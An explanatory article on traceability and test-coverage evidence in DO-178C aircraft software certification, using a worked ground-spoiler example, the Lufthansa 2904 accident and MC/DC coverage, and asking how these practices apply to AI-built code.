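# Traceability requirements in safety-critical software certification, and whether they can extend to AI-built systems

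## What software certification asks for

In safety certification, a public authority accepts that a machine or plant poses no unacceptable risk of harm. When software controls the machine, as in an airliner's flight controls or a nuclear reactor's shutdown system, much of the evidence takes the form of traceability, which means recorded links between items, such as a requirement and the code that implements it, that a reader can follow in both directions. Engineers developed traceability for code that people write from requirements that people have reviewed. Whether it can extend to code that an AI system writes, or to components that nobody writes line by line, depends on its purpose.

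Rushby explains in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011) that aviation regulators approve software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine, after agreeing with the manufacturer on which regulations apply and how to show compliance. Nuclear regulators likewise judge protection software as part of a plant. One reason is that a fault in code does harm only through what the machine does with it. For example, a routine that misreads a fuel gauge is a hazard if its output controls a pump, but only a nuisance if its output goes to a maintenance log.

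### Why the evidence is about development

With records of enough pumps, an engineer can estimate how often wear will cause the next one to fail. Software does not wear out, but it fails when some combination of inputs triggers a mistake that was there from the start, and every copy in the fleet contains the same mistake.

Testing alone cannot show that software is safe enough, because the tolerable failure rates are so low. For a failure that would bring down an aircraft, regulators use a figure of about one in a billion per flight hour, and a single test rig would need more than 100,000 years to run for a billion hours. Rushby gives a rough derivation of the figure. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about ten million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten potentially catastrophic failures apiece, then keeping the whole fleet free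 of catastrophe for its lifetime requires that each failure occur no more than about once in a billion hours.

So regulators instead accept evidence that the developers worked out what the software must do, built that and nothing else, and checked each step. Safety targets are failure rates, but this evidence concerns only correctness, and developers of more critical software produce more of it. This raises the question, which Rushby calls a conundrum, of why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower failure rate.

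The answer he favours relies on the idea of perfect software, which would never suffer a safety failure however long it ran. Nobody can be certain that a given program is perfect, but more checking can reasonably raise the probability that it is. Since perfect software never fails, the chance of failure on any given demand cannot be larger than the chance that the software is imperfect. This explains why more checking should make failure less likely, but it does not show that any particular set of checks reduces the chance of failure to one in a billion.

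The historical record is the better support. Rushby wrote in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to a software error. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes came later, and their cause lay more in the requirements than in the code. Rushby thinks the standards work, but that safety culture, long experience and the slow pace of change in aircraft design may also explain the record. Those other factors do not automatically apply to a new way of making software.

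### DO-178C and its legal standing

DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, sets out the certification evidence for aircraft software. RTCA, an American standards body, publishes it, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes the same content as ED-12C. The first version appeared in 1982. DO-178B, a complete rewrite, followed in December 1992 and introduced the current scheme of levels. DO-178C, dated December 2011, was deliberately an update of DO-178B rather than another rewrite.

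None of these standards is law. The binding rule for large aeroplanes in the United States is section 25.1309, which requires more severe failures to be less probable. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains how to meet that rule for whole systems in *System Design and Analysis* (2024). In a separate advisory circular on software, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), it accepts DO-178C as one means of showing compliance, "but not the only means". A manufacturer that chooses this route must follow the circular in all applicable respects. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency takes the same position in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), adding that any alternative must give an equivalent level of software safety and needs the agency's approval.

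Compliance with DO-178B was voluntary, but Holloway notes in *Explicate ‘78* (2015) that it had been the primary way to get airliner software approved for about two decades.

The alternatives are harder to use than the wording suggests. An applicant who proposes one has to show that it serves the intent of the objectives it replaces, and Rushby points out that for most objectives nobody wrote the intent down. When Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the argument behind DO-178C for NASA and the FAA in *Explicate ’78*, they repeatedly found no stated reason why a given set of objectives should be enough. They report that the drafting committee agreed that nearly all of the objectives were needed, but agreed much less on why each was there. Anyone who wants to substitute a new kind of evidence for an old one, as developers using AI will, faces this problem.

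Other industries have relatives of DO-178C: IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles.

### From hazard to assurance level

How much evidence a piece of software needs depends on the worst that could happen if it went wrong. The work starts at the level of the aircraft with a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers list the functions, ask how each could fail and grade how severe the result would be. A function may be lost, work incorrectly or act when it shouldn't, and Rushby notes that the last two are often more serious than loss. He gives the example of a fire in the cargo hold. An automatic system to detect and suppress fires reduces that hazard, but engineers then have to consider how the new system might fail and what new hazards it brings.

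Safety engineers assign the software a design assurance level, from A to E, based on the severity of the failures it could contribute to. DO-178C sets a list of objectives for each level. An objective is something the developer must achieve and show. For example, the developer must show that the source code complies with the most detailed requirements, which can be coded without further design. The developer largely decides how to achieve each objective.

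| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Objectives | Of these, with independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 71 | 33 (or 30) |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 69 | 21 (or 18) |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | 8 (or 5) |
| D | Minor | – | 26 | 5 (or 2) |
| E | No safety effect | – | 0 | 0 |

The objective counts, and the higher figures in the last column, come from a company that sells verification tools, in Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*. Independence means that someone other than the author of an item checks it, or that a tool gives equivalent verification. Other tables in circulation put the independence counts three lower at each level, and these are the figures in brackets. The lower count looks more likely to be right. For Level B, Holloway and Graydon name thirteen verification objectives that need independence,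 and the quality-assurance objectives, which also need it, would bring the total to about eighteen. (Older texts that give 66, 65, 57 and 28 objectives are counting DO-178B.)

The number of objectives rises unevenly from level to level. Moving from Level D to Level C adds 36, because Level C is where detailed requirements and source code come under examination, while moving from B to A adds only two. The top levels differ mostly in who does the checking and in how strictly they measure how much of the code the tests exercise. Of the 71 objectives, 43 concern verification, according to Rapita Systems' *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle*.

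All of this depends on work done outside DO-178C. A separate safety process sets the level, and if it sets the level too low, developers who follow the standard will do too little. Holloway and Graydon make the same point about requirements. DO-178C is about building software that meets its requirements, which makes the software safe only if the requirements include everything that safety needs. A developer can therefore meet every objective and still correctly implement bad requirements.

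### From requirement to test

Traceability records a chain of links from the aircraft down to the bits in the computer. Suppose, for example, that an aircraft has a fuel tank in each wing and a pump that can move fuel between them.

- **System requirement:** the aircraft shall keep the difference between the two tanks below 500 kg. This concerns the aircraft, and part of the job of meeting it falls to software.
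- **High-level requirement:** when the left tank has held over 400 kg more than the right for five seconds, the software shall switch on the transfer pump. This states what the software must do, as seen from outside it.
- **Low-level requirement:** every 100 milliseconds, subtract the right reading from the left; if the result is above 400, add one to a counter, otherwise set the counter to zero; when the counter reaches 50, set the pump command to "on". A programmer can write code from this without asking anyone anything further.
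- **Source code:** the few lines, in a language such as C or Ada, that do this.
- **Object code:** the machine instructions that a compiler, itself a program, produces from the source code. This is what flies.
- **Test:** feed the object code a difference of 401 kg for five seconds and check that the pump command comes on; then feed it 399 kg and check that it does not.

In practice, the chain branches, because one high-level requirement often needs several low-level ones and one low-level requirement may serve several above it. George Romanski, president of the verification company Verocel, describes this in an interview with Electronic Design, *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment* (2014). He insists that the tests must come from the requirements and never from the code. A test generated from the code will confirm whatever the code does, including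 its mistakes.

Sometimes a designer adds behaviour that no higher-level requirement calls for. In the fuel example, a programmer worried about faulty sensors might want the software to ignore any reading that jumps by more than 50 kg at once. That would be a derived requirement, and it must go back to the safety engineers, who may realise that a ruptured tank also produces sudden jumps.

### Who does the checking

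Most reviewing happens inside the company that builds the software. Colleagues of the author compare high-level requirements with system requirements, low-level requirements with high-level ones, and code with low-level requirements. At Level B and above, many of these comparisons require independence, meaning that someone other than the author must make them. Holloway and Graydon's list for Level B includes the checks that each level of requirements complies with the one above it and that the source code complies with the low-level requirements, but not the checks that the trace links are in place. An author may therefore verify the links, but someone else must judge whether the linked code meets the requirement.

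The applicant submits only a short set of documents to the regulator, chiefly a plan, an index of the software's configuration and a summary of the completed work, and must provide the rest if the regulator asks. The FAA may decide not to take part in the liaison process for a given project.

In the United States, designated engineering representatives (DERs) do much of the oversight. These engineers work for the companies concerned, but the FAA approves them to act on its behalf. They review the project at set stages, and Romanski reports that many of them ask his company to explain how particular high-level and low-level requirements relate. Rushby concedes that the arrangement can look like a fox guarding a henhouse. The case for it is that a DER may know the system better than any outsider could, and that the FAA could not otherwise put enough people on the job. Certification already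 depends on a limited supply of qualified people who read requirements and ask questions about them.

### Does every line trace to a reviewed requirement?

For aircraft software at Levels A, B and C, source code must trace to low-level requirements, those to high-level requirements, and those to system requirements. Derived requirements, which have no parent, go to the safety engineers instead. People often summarise the certification requirements by saying that every line of safety-critical code traces to a requirement that a human has reviewed. That is roughly true at these levels, though one link usually covers a function or a block of code rather than a single line.

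At Level D, DO-178C sets no objective for tracing source code to anything. The developer must still trace high-level requirements to system requirements and test the finished object code against the high-level requirements. The FAA and EASA do not count source code as part of the approved design data at this level. DO-178C sets no objectives for Level E.

DO-178C has never required a person to review every artefact, but somebody must be able to show why each check is believable. When a person does the review, at Level C that person may be the artefact's author. At every level, a tool may take over a check from a person if the developer either verifies the tool's output or produces evidence that the tool can be trusted, a process known as tool qualification.

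### Neural networks and language models

Two kinds of AI make different links in this chain hard to establish. The first is a neural network, a mathematical function made of many simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on the total. A training procedure compares the network's outputs with examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Engineers choose the structure and the examples, but nobody writes down the resulting behaviour, so a network that steers an aircraft contains no line of code that an engineer could link to a low-level requirement.

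A large language model is a neural network trained on text, including program code, to predict what comes next. It can turn a written request into a working program by predicting one fragment after another. The model's weights are as opaque as any other neural network's, but the program is ordinary source code, which a person can read, test and trace.

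## Writing requirements and tracing code to them

One small software function, the control of an airliner's ground spoilers, can show how engineers write requirements, trace code to them and check the links. Ground spoilers are panels on top of the wings that swing up after touchdown and destroy most of the wings' lift, so that the aircraft's weight settles on its wheels and the brakes can grip. In flight the same movement could cause a crash, so the software has to work out whether the aircraft has landed.

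Suppose the software extends the spoilers when the throttles are at idle and either there is weight on the wheels or the wheels are turning faster than some threshold. Either sign of a landing is enough because, after a gentle touchdown, the wheels may spin up before they bear much weight. The throttle condition prevents the spoilers from extending during take-off, when the aircraft is also rolling along the runway.

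### Requirements at the level of the aircraft and the software

System engineers first write down what the aircraft must do:

- SYS-1: Within one second of touching down with the throttles at idle, the aircraft shall extend its ground spoilers.
- SYS-2: The ground spoilers shall not extend in flight.

Software engineers then turn these into high-level requirements:

- HLR-1: When there is weight on the wheels or the wheel speed is above 72 knots, and the throttles are at idle, the software shall command the spoilers to extend.
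- HLR-2: At all other times, the software shall command the spoilers to retract.

Before design begins from these requirements, a reviewer checks them against seven criteria in DO-178C. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (Zrelli, Misson and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a review checklist based on these criteria. A reviewer could apply the criteria to HLR-1 as follows.

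| Criterion | What a reviewer might ask about HLR-1 |
|---|---|
| Complies with the system requirements | Will the spoilers extend after every landing, and never in flight? |
| Accurate and consistent | Does "weight on the wheels" mean one main landing-gear leg or both? Does any other requirement conflict with this one? |
| Compatible with the target computer | Can the computer read the sensors often enough to react within a second? |
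| Verifiable | Can a tester set up each condition and observe the command? "Above 72 knots" allows this, while "at high speed" would not. |
| Conforms to standards | Does the wording follow the project's own written rules for requirements? |
| Traceable to system requirements | Is there a recorded link to SYS-1 and SYS-2? |
| Algorithms are accurate | Does the conversion from wheel rotation to knots allow for worn tyres? |

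Reviews are meant to find ambiguities like whether HLR-1 means one leg or both. Two programmers could read the requirement, write different code and each believe they had followed it.

HLR-1 also leaves out what the software should do when something breaks, such as when a wheel-speed sensor stops sending. NASA expects requirements to be complete and detailed enough to include boundary conditions, according to its guidance on analysing software requirements. DO-178C deals with faults partly through robustness tests, which feed the software abnormal inputs. According to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's own certification engineers, developers have to base these tests on requirements as well. So if no requirement gives the correct response to a silent sensor, a tester has nothing to compare the result with, and the developer has to add the missing requirement.

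Zrelli and colleagues give a realistic example of the problems reviewers find in requirements. They developed software that steers a drone away from other aircraft, working to the objectives for Level B. Before the human review, they rewrote the requirements in Alloy, a formal language with a tool that searches for situations in which a stated property fails. They used it to check whether the drone manoeuvres away from every threat it identifies, and the tool found a case in which it did not. One requirement did not specify when a manoeuvre should begin, and another gave no order of priority for simultaneous threats.

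The team tightened both requirements, added two more with a written rationale, and ran the search again without finding a failure. This is weaker than a proof because Alloy only examines situations up to a chosen size. A reviewer who had not drafted the requirements then checked all 16, and the completed checklist records defects in accuracy and verifiability, which the team corrected during implementation. The project was a research case study and the team did not fully complete the integration phase, so it is evidence of how requirements go wrong rather than of what a regulator would accept.

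### Low-level requirements

Once the reviewer and author agree that "weight on the wheels" means weight on both main legs, a designer can write the low-level requirements. The software runs every 50 milliseconds.

- LLR-1: Set *weight* to true when the switches on both main-gear struts read "compressed"; otherwise set it to false.
- LLR-2: Set *spinning* to true when the wheel speeds on both main legs are above 72 knots; otherwise set it to false.
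- LLR-3: Set *idle* to true when both throttle levers read "idle"; otherwise set it to false.
- LLR-4: Set *ready* to true when *weight* or *spinning* is true, and *idle* is true; otherwise set it to false.
- LLR-5: Command the spoilers to extend once *ready* has been true for ten cycles in a row; otherwise command them to retract.

A reviewer then applies the same criteria again, this time comparing each low-level requirement with the high-level ones above it.

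### The derived requirement

LLR-5 adds a waiting time that HLR-1 does not specify. The designer worried that a strut switch might flicker in turbulence, so LLR-5 requires ten consecutive readings, or half a second's worth, before the software acts. This addition makes LLR-5 a derived requirement, even though it traces to HLR-1 and HLR-2. DO-178C clarified the definition of derived requirements, and the FAA guide explains that it now covers functionality beyond what the higher-level requirements specify.

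Half a second may matter for safety because an aircraft rolling at 150 knots covers almost 40 metres in that time. If it bounces before the count reaches ten, the count starts again from zero. The designer may not know how often aircraft bounce or how much runway the performance calculations leave to spare. The safety engineers should know, or can find out, so the designer has to send them the requirement and the reason for it.

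For derived high-level requirements, the duty applies at every level from A to D. The *Transition from Requirements Review Checklist* (2022), a form for reviewing projects at the end of this phase, includes an item on whether developers have given these requirements to the system safety assessment. DO-178C also requires developers to send them to the engineers responsible for the whole system. The FAA tells its certification engineers to look for evidence that developers sent the requirements and that the system engineers replied. Without a reply, nobody can tell whether anyone considered the half-second wait.

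This step depends on the designer noticing that a requirement is derived. A designer who sees the wait as an ordinary implementation detail will link LLR-5 to HLR-1. The trace table will then look complete, and the safety engineers will never hear about the wait.

### The code and its links

A programmer might write the function like this in C, where `&&` means "and" and `||` means "or":

```c
weight   = left_strut && right_strut;                            /* 1 */
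spinning = left_speed > 72 && right_speed > 72;                  /* 2 */
idle     = left_throttle == IDLE && right_throttle == IDLE;      /* 3 */
ready    = (weight || spinning) && idle;                         /* 4 */
if (ready) count = min(count + 1, 10); else count = 0;           /* 5 */
if (count == 10) command = EXTEND; else command = RETRACT;       /* 6 */
if (flaps == UP) command = RETRACT;                              /* 7 */
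```

The developer records six kinds of links, which DO-178C calls trace data: system requirements to high-level requirements, high-level to low-level requirements, low-level requirements to source code, requirements to test cases, test cases to test procedures, and test procedures to results. A test case states the inputs and the expected output, while a procedure gives the steps for running it. According to the FAA guide, two-way links were already the practice under DO-178B, although the older text obscured this, and DO-178C's main addition was to make trace data a separate item that the developer has to produce.

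Three tests exist so far. T1 compresses both struts with the wheels still and the throttles at idle, and checks that the spoilers extend. It then releases one strut and checks that they retract. T2 repeats the first part of T1 with one throttle above idle and checks that the spoilers stay retracted. T3 makes *ready* true for nine cycles and then for ten, and checks that the spoilers extend only in the second case.

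| Comes from | Low-level requirement | Code line | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLR-1 | LLR-1 (weight) | 1 | T1 | Pass |
| HLR-1 | LLR-2 (wheel speed) | 2 | none | – |
| HLR-1 | LLR-3 (throttles) | 3 | T2 | Pass |
| HLR-1 | LLR-4 (ready) | 4 | T1, T2 | Pass |
| HLR-1, HLR-2; derived | LLR-5 (half-second wait) | 5, 6 | T3 | Pass |
| none | none | 7 | none | – |

NASA recommends this kind of matrix because a single table lets engineers trace in both directions. They fill it in from left to right as the project advances, and can later read left from any piece of design or code to find where it came from. In this matrix, the test cell for LLR-2 is empty, and line 7 has no source listed to its left.

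### The untested requirement

LLR-2 has code but no test, so the developer must write one from the requirement. The test should leave the struts uncompressed, set both wheels to 73 knots and check that the spoilers extend, then slow one wheel to 71 knots and check that they retract. If the result is wrong, the developer records the discrepancy in a problem report and tracks it until someone resolves it.

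If the programmer had typed 720 instead of 72 in line 2, all the existing tests would still pass, because T1 relies on the struts. The mistake would matter only on a landing too light to compress the struts, when the wheel-speed condition is the only one left. Even with the new test, the tests would fall short of Level A, which requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Under MC/DC, tests must show that each of the three conditions in line 4 can change the outcome by itself.

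### The orphan line

Line 7 traces to no requirement. Engineers often call such code an orphan. The programmer perhaps reasoned that pilots cruise with the flaps up and land with them down, so retracting the spoilers whenever the flaps are up would give extra protection in flight. The tests might not reveal the line, because the testers worked from requirements that never mention flaps and may have left the flaps down throughout.

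The developer can delete the line and repeat the affected reviews and tests, or decide that the behaviour is worth having and write a requirement for it. That would be a derived requirement, so it would go to the safety engineers. They would probably object, because line 7 would keep the spoilers retracted when an aircraft lands with its flaps up. Flaps sometimes jam, and an aircraft that has to land that way comes in much faster than usual and needs its spoilers even more.

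The developer may not fill the empty cell by writing a requirement that describes the line of code and linking the two without further thought, because that would complete the table without making the aircraft safer.

DO-178C calls code like line 7 extraneous code, meaning code that does not trace to any system or software requirement. Dead code is a type of extraneous code that is left behind by a development error and cannot run. For example, an instruction for the case where `count` exceeds 10 would be dead, because line 5 keeps `count` from exceeding 10. Line 7 is more worrying because it can run. The developer should normally remove dead code too, and check that removing it has no other effect.

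Deactivated code is different because it has requirements and developers include it on purpose. Suppose the manufacturer also sells a longer version of the aircraft, with an additional pair of spoilers, and loads the same software into both. The code for the additional pair is deactivated on the shorter aircraft. The developer keeps this code but must show that it cannot run by accident or interfere with the rest of the software. The FAA guide adds that the deactivated code must itself comply with the standard. DO-178B left this unclear, and some developers had addressed only the mechanism that kept the code switched off.

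### How much code one link should cover

The table above links individual lines, which is finer than the usual practice of linking whole functions or blocks. If the developer had put all seven lines into one function and linked it to HLR-1, there would be no empty cell next to line 7. Someone would have to find the orphan by comparing the function with its requirements line by line.

Very fine-grained tracing creates more links to write and check, and almost every edit breaks some of them. A reviewer who faces thousands of trivial links may also stop thinking about whether each one makes sense.

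Romanski told Electronic Design that Verocel gives each link its own identifier, version number and status, from "initial" to "passed" or "failed". Where the relationship between two requirements is not obvious, an engineer attaches a commentary justifying it, and somebody reviews that too. In the spoiler example, a commentary on the link between HLR-1 and LLR-1 would record why the designer chose both legs. Without it, a later maintainer might wrongly simplify the condition, or an auditor might never question the choice.

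### The quality of real trace data

Few projects have tables as tidy as the one above. *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability* (Rempel, 2016) describes how earlier researchers examined trace data that makers of medical devices had submitted to the United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The makers had all tried to follow the FDA's published guidance, but almost all the submissions had serious deficiencies. Links were missing or redundant, some kinds of link were absent altogether, and granularity was so uneven that it was very hard to understand why individual links existed.

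Companies had prepared these documents for a regulator, so carelessness about an internal record can't be the whole explanation. Rempel's diagnosis is that projects seldom plan their traceability and often add it as an afterthought. Rempel and Mäder (2016) point out in *A quality model for the systematic assessment of requirements traceability* that the people who create and maintain the links make mistakes. Links also become outdated as the software changes. This evidence comes from medical devices, and aviation's closer oversight may well produce better data, but the human sources of error are the same.

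A link added at the end of a project is weaker evidence than one recorded as the code was written, even if both are correct. When a programmer works from LLR-2 and records the fact, the record shows where line 2 came from. Someone who searches the finished program for code that seems to match LLR-2 can report only a resemblance, and has a strong incentive to find one.

There is better evidence that links are useful once they exist. In *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability when evolving and maintaining a software system?*, Mäder and Egyed (2015) gave 71 people real maintenance tasks on two existing software projects. Participants had trace links for only half of the tasks. They sketched their solutions on paper so that the study would measure how well they solved the problem rather than how well they could program. With links, they worked on average 24% faster and produced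 50% more correct solutions.

That is a large effect, and it makes sense, since somebody who has to change how the spoilers respond to wheel speed can go straight to line 2. But the experiment concerned only maintenance, and the changes were sketched on paper, not finished and tested. It also compared having links with having none, and did not test trace data with some links missing, like that in the FDA submissions. A maintainer using such data may wrongly conclude that a part of the program is unaffected because no link leads there.

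### Recovering links automatically

Making links by hand is slow and error-prone, so researchers have tried to recover them automatically from finished documents and code. Older methods compare vocabulary. If LLR-2 and line 2 both contain "spinning" and "speed", and few other parts of the program do, the method proposes a link. A language model can also link passages that express the same meaning in different words. Because a project with 1,000 requirements and 1,000 functions has a million possible pairs, systems that use a language model typically run a quick search for likely pairs first, then use the model to check each of those.

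Precision, the share of proposed links that are correct, and recall, the share of correct links that are proposed, measure how well a method performs. Suppose a project has 1,000 correct links and a tool proposes 1,200, of which 900 are correct. Its precision is 75% and its recall is 90%. Rejecting the 300 false links is tedious but possible, because an engineer can check each one in the tool's output. The 100 missing links are harder to deal with, because no list shows where to look.

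Even good precision and recall scores leave a problem for certification. Researchers calculate them against a set of links they assume are correct, usually made by people. The scores therefore measure how closely the tool reproduces those people's judgement, and real trace data is often poor.

Orphans are also where a plausible guess does the most damage. A tool asked which requirement line 7 implements might well propose HLR-2, since both concern commanding the spoilers to retract "at other times". That would be wrong, because HLR-2 applies only when the conditions in HLR-1 are not met, and line 7 retracts the spoilers even when they are met. If a busy engineer accepts the link, line 7 no longer appears as an orphan, which was the only visible sign of a problem. Automated recovery is therefore more useful for checking links that people have already made, or suggesting ones they may have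 forgotten, than for filling gaps in the table.

### Lufthansa 2904

Good trace links cannot help if the requirement is wrong, as an accident involving real ground spoilers shows. On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt, ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw, hit an embankment and caught fire. Two of the 70 people on board died. The *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) describes the braking logic and gives an almost second-by-second account of the accident.

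The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and flew the approach about 20 knots faster than normal. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, explains in his notes to *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* that the extra speed gives pilots a reserve in case the wind suddenly drops. If it doesn't drop, the aircraft reaches the runway too fast, and its wings still carry some of its weight after touchdown.

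There was also a crosswind, so the pilot landed with the right wing low. The right main gear touched down 770 metres past the start of the 2,800-metre runway, and the left touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres.

On the A320, the ground spoilers would extend only if the struts on both main legs were compressed, each by a load of at least 6,300 kg, or if the wheels on both main legs were turning faster than 72 knots. During those nine seconds, neither condition was met. The thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards, also stayed locked, because they required both struts to be compressed whatever the wheel speed. The crew could not override either lock. The spoilers were fully extended two seconds after the left gear touched down, but by then too little runway was left, and the aircraft ran off the end at 72 knots.

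The spoiler function in the example would have done the same. LLR-1 and LLR-2 both require both legs, so *weight* and *spinning* would have stayed false, which would have kept *ready* false too. The half-second wait would then have added slightly more delay. The trace table would not show any of this, and it could have been complete in both directions with a pass in every row.

Accounts of the accident often say that the braking logic worked as specified. The commission did not use those words, but its findings support the claim, and nothing in its report suggests a fault in the code. It found that the aircraft was serviceable and described the conditions under which the spoilers and reversers would deploy. The flight recorder shows that both systems responded once the left strut compressed.

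The commission considered the crew's decisions, not the logic, the main cause. The crew landed with a tailwind well beyond the aircraft's 10-knot limit when they could still have abandoned the landing. The commission ranked design features that limited the use of the brakes second, together with gaps in the operations manual. It estimated that the aircraft would have needed about 310 metres more runway to stop. The aircraft travelled 755 metres during the nine-second delay, so the delay was probably important, although the report does not calculate where the aircraft would have stopped without it.

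The designers required agreement from both legs because spoilers that extend in flight are catastrophic, and the requirement protects against a faulty switch or a brief touch of one wheel. Any looser condition gives up some of that protection. The commission recommended that the manufacturer analyse whether crews could have an emergency override, but did not propose a looser condition. Ladkin examined the description of the braking system in the pilots' manual. When he rewrote it in a formal notation, he found ambiguities and omissions, so pilots also had an imperfect statement of when their brakes would work.

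Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has studied the subject for decades, argues that most software-related accidents come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. Often the software does exactly what its developers intended, but in circumstances they had not considered. Rushby takes a similar view of aircraft software. One encouraging reading is that tracing, reviewing and testing keep most coding errors from doing harm. The pattern also means that better tracing of code would prevent few of the remaining accidents.

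In the spoiler example, the best chance of preventing an accident like the one at Warsaw comes when a reviewer checks HLR-1 against the first criterion, whether the spoilers will extend after every landing. The reviewer could answer yes in good faith. To answer no, they would have to imagine an aircraft landing too fast in heavy rain, with one wing low and only one landing gear leg on the ground.

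## Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise

Once the spoiler function has tests, the developer needs to know whether there are enough of them. DO-178C uses two measures in a fixed order. The first is requirements coverage, a check that every requirement has tests, including tests with abnormal inputs. The developer then measures structural coverage by recording which parts of the code those tests exercise.

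The two measures catch opposite mistakes. Chilenski and Kurtz (2007), in *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Report*, picture the requirements and the code as two overlapping areas. If a programmer forgets to implement a requirement, the test for that requirement will fail, but structural coverage will usually miss the omission because there is no code to leave uncovered. Structural coverage may, however, reveal code that nobody asked for, which tests written from the requirements aren't designed to run.

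Measuring coverage only works if the tests come from the requirements. Tests written from the code would confirm the code's mistakes, and they do not count towards the coverage objectives. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, warn that the phrase "MC/DC testing" does harm because coverage is a measure, not a kind of test.

### Statement, decision and MC/DC coverage

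Line 4 of the spoiler code sets *ready* to true when *idle* is true and at least one of *weight* and *spinning* is true. With A for *weight*, B for *spinning* and C for *idle*, the expression is (A or B) and C. Each letter is a condition, and the whole expression is a decision, even though line 4 contains no "if".

**Statement coverage**, which Levels A, B and C require, means that the tests run every statement at least once. One test is enough for line 4, such as TFT (A true, B false, C true), for which *ready* should be true. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and" before *idle*, this test would still pass, but the spoilers would extend in flight whenever the pilots pulled the throttles back to idle.

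**Decision coverage**, which Levels A and B require, means that the tests make every decision come out both true and false. Adding the test FFT, for which *ready* should be false, achieves this. But a program that checked only the struts would pass both tests, and its spoilers would extend during the take-off run.

**MC/DC**, which only Level A requires, also calls for each condition to take both values and to change the outcome while the others stay fixed. Four tests achieve this for line 4.

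| Test | Weight (A) | Spinning (B) | Idle (C) | Ready | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | true | false | true | true | Weight on the wheels, wheels still slow |
| FFT | false | false | true | false | In the air, throttles at idle |
| FTT | false | true | true | true | Light landing, wheels spinning |
| TFF | true | false | false | false | Start of the take-off run |

TFT and FFT differ only in A and give different outcomes, so they show that A affects the outcome. FTT and FFT show the same for B, and TFT and TFF show it for C.

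The developer already has three of these. T1 covers TFT and FFT, and T2 covers TFF. The test that LLR-2 lacked would have covered the fourth, FTT. MC/DC would have revealed that gap, because wheel speed never changed the outcome in the existing tests. Statement coverage would have missed it, since lines 2 and 4 run in every cycle regardless of the state of the wheels.

With that test added, line 4 is complete, but lines 1 to 3 still do not meet Level A. Each combines a left-hand and a right-hand reading, and the tests vary only one of the two. T1 releases one strut, for example, so the developer has to add a test that releases the other. One of these two tests has the right strut compressed and the left one free, as on Lufthansa flight 2904 during the nine seconds before its left gear touched down. That test would pass, because the spoilers would stay retracted, as the requirements specify.

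### How many tests MC/DC takes

MC/DC generally requires at least *n* + 1 tests for a decision with *n* conditions, while testing every combination requires 2ⁿ. For the three conditions in line 4, the minimum is generally four tests for MC/DC, compared with eight for every combination. For 20 conditions, the numbers are 21 and 1,048,576.

Decisions with many conditions are rare, but they do occur. Hayhurst and colleagues list the logical expressions in five Level A units from two aircraft models in 1995. About 81% of the 20,256 expressions had a single condition, for which MC/DC and decision coverage are the same. But 42 had more than 15 conditions, and at least one had 36 or more. Testing every combination of 36 conditions would take about 22 years at 100 tests a second.

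Because MC/DC requires fewer tests, it can miss some mistakes. If the programmer had written "A or B, but not both" in line 4, all four tests in the table would pass, since none of them makes A and B true together. The spoilers would then retract in an ordinary firm landing, when the struts are compressed and the wheels are spinning. MC/DC also requires only that a comparison be true in one test and false in another. Wheel speeds of 0 and 150 knots would meet that requirement for line 2 even if the threshold were 100 instead of 72. Hayhurst and colleagues recommend testing just below, exactly at and just above the threshold, which a careful tester would do anyway when working from LLR-2.

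The layout of the code also affects which tests satisfy MC/DC. Suppose line 4 were split into two lines, one combining A and B and the other combining the result with C. Three tests, TFT, FTF and FFT, would then give MC/DC for each line. But B is true only in FTF, where the throttles keep *ready* false anyway, so wheel speed never affects the final outcome in these tests.

### What uncovered code can mean

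When the tests leave some code uncovered, the developer should find the cause under DO-178C, which lists four possibilities. Writing a test just to run that code is the quickest fix and raises the coverage percentage, but it may hide the reason for the gap.

| Cause | Example | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Missing test | No test moves the right-hand throttle alone | Write the test from LLR-3 |
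| Missing requirement | The code handles a silent wheel-speed sensor, but no requirement mentions one | Write the requirement, send it to the safety engineers if it is derived, then test against it |
| Dead code | An instruction for the case where `count` exceeds 10 | Remove it and check that nothing else changes |
| Deactivated code | Control of the extra spoilers on the longer aircraft | Show that it cannot run by accident on the shorter one, and verify it for the aircraft that uses it |

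The code may also be wrong. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of a requirement for "A, and either B or C but not both", where the programmer typed B in place of A. The code happened to give the right answers on four reviewed tests. Those tests would have achieved MC/DC on the correct code but did not on the faulty code. An engineer who went back to the requirement to write the missing test would find the mistake.

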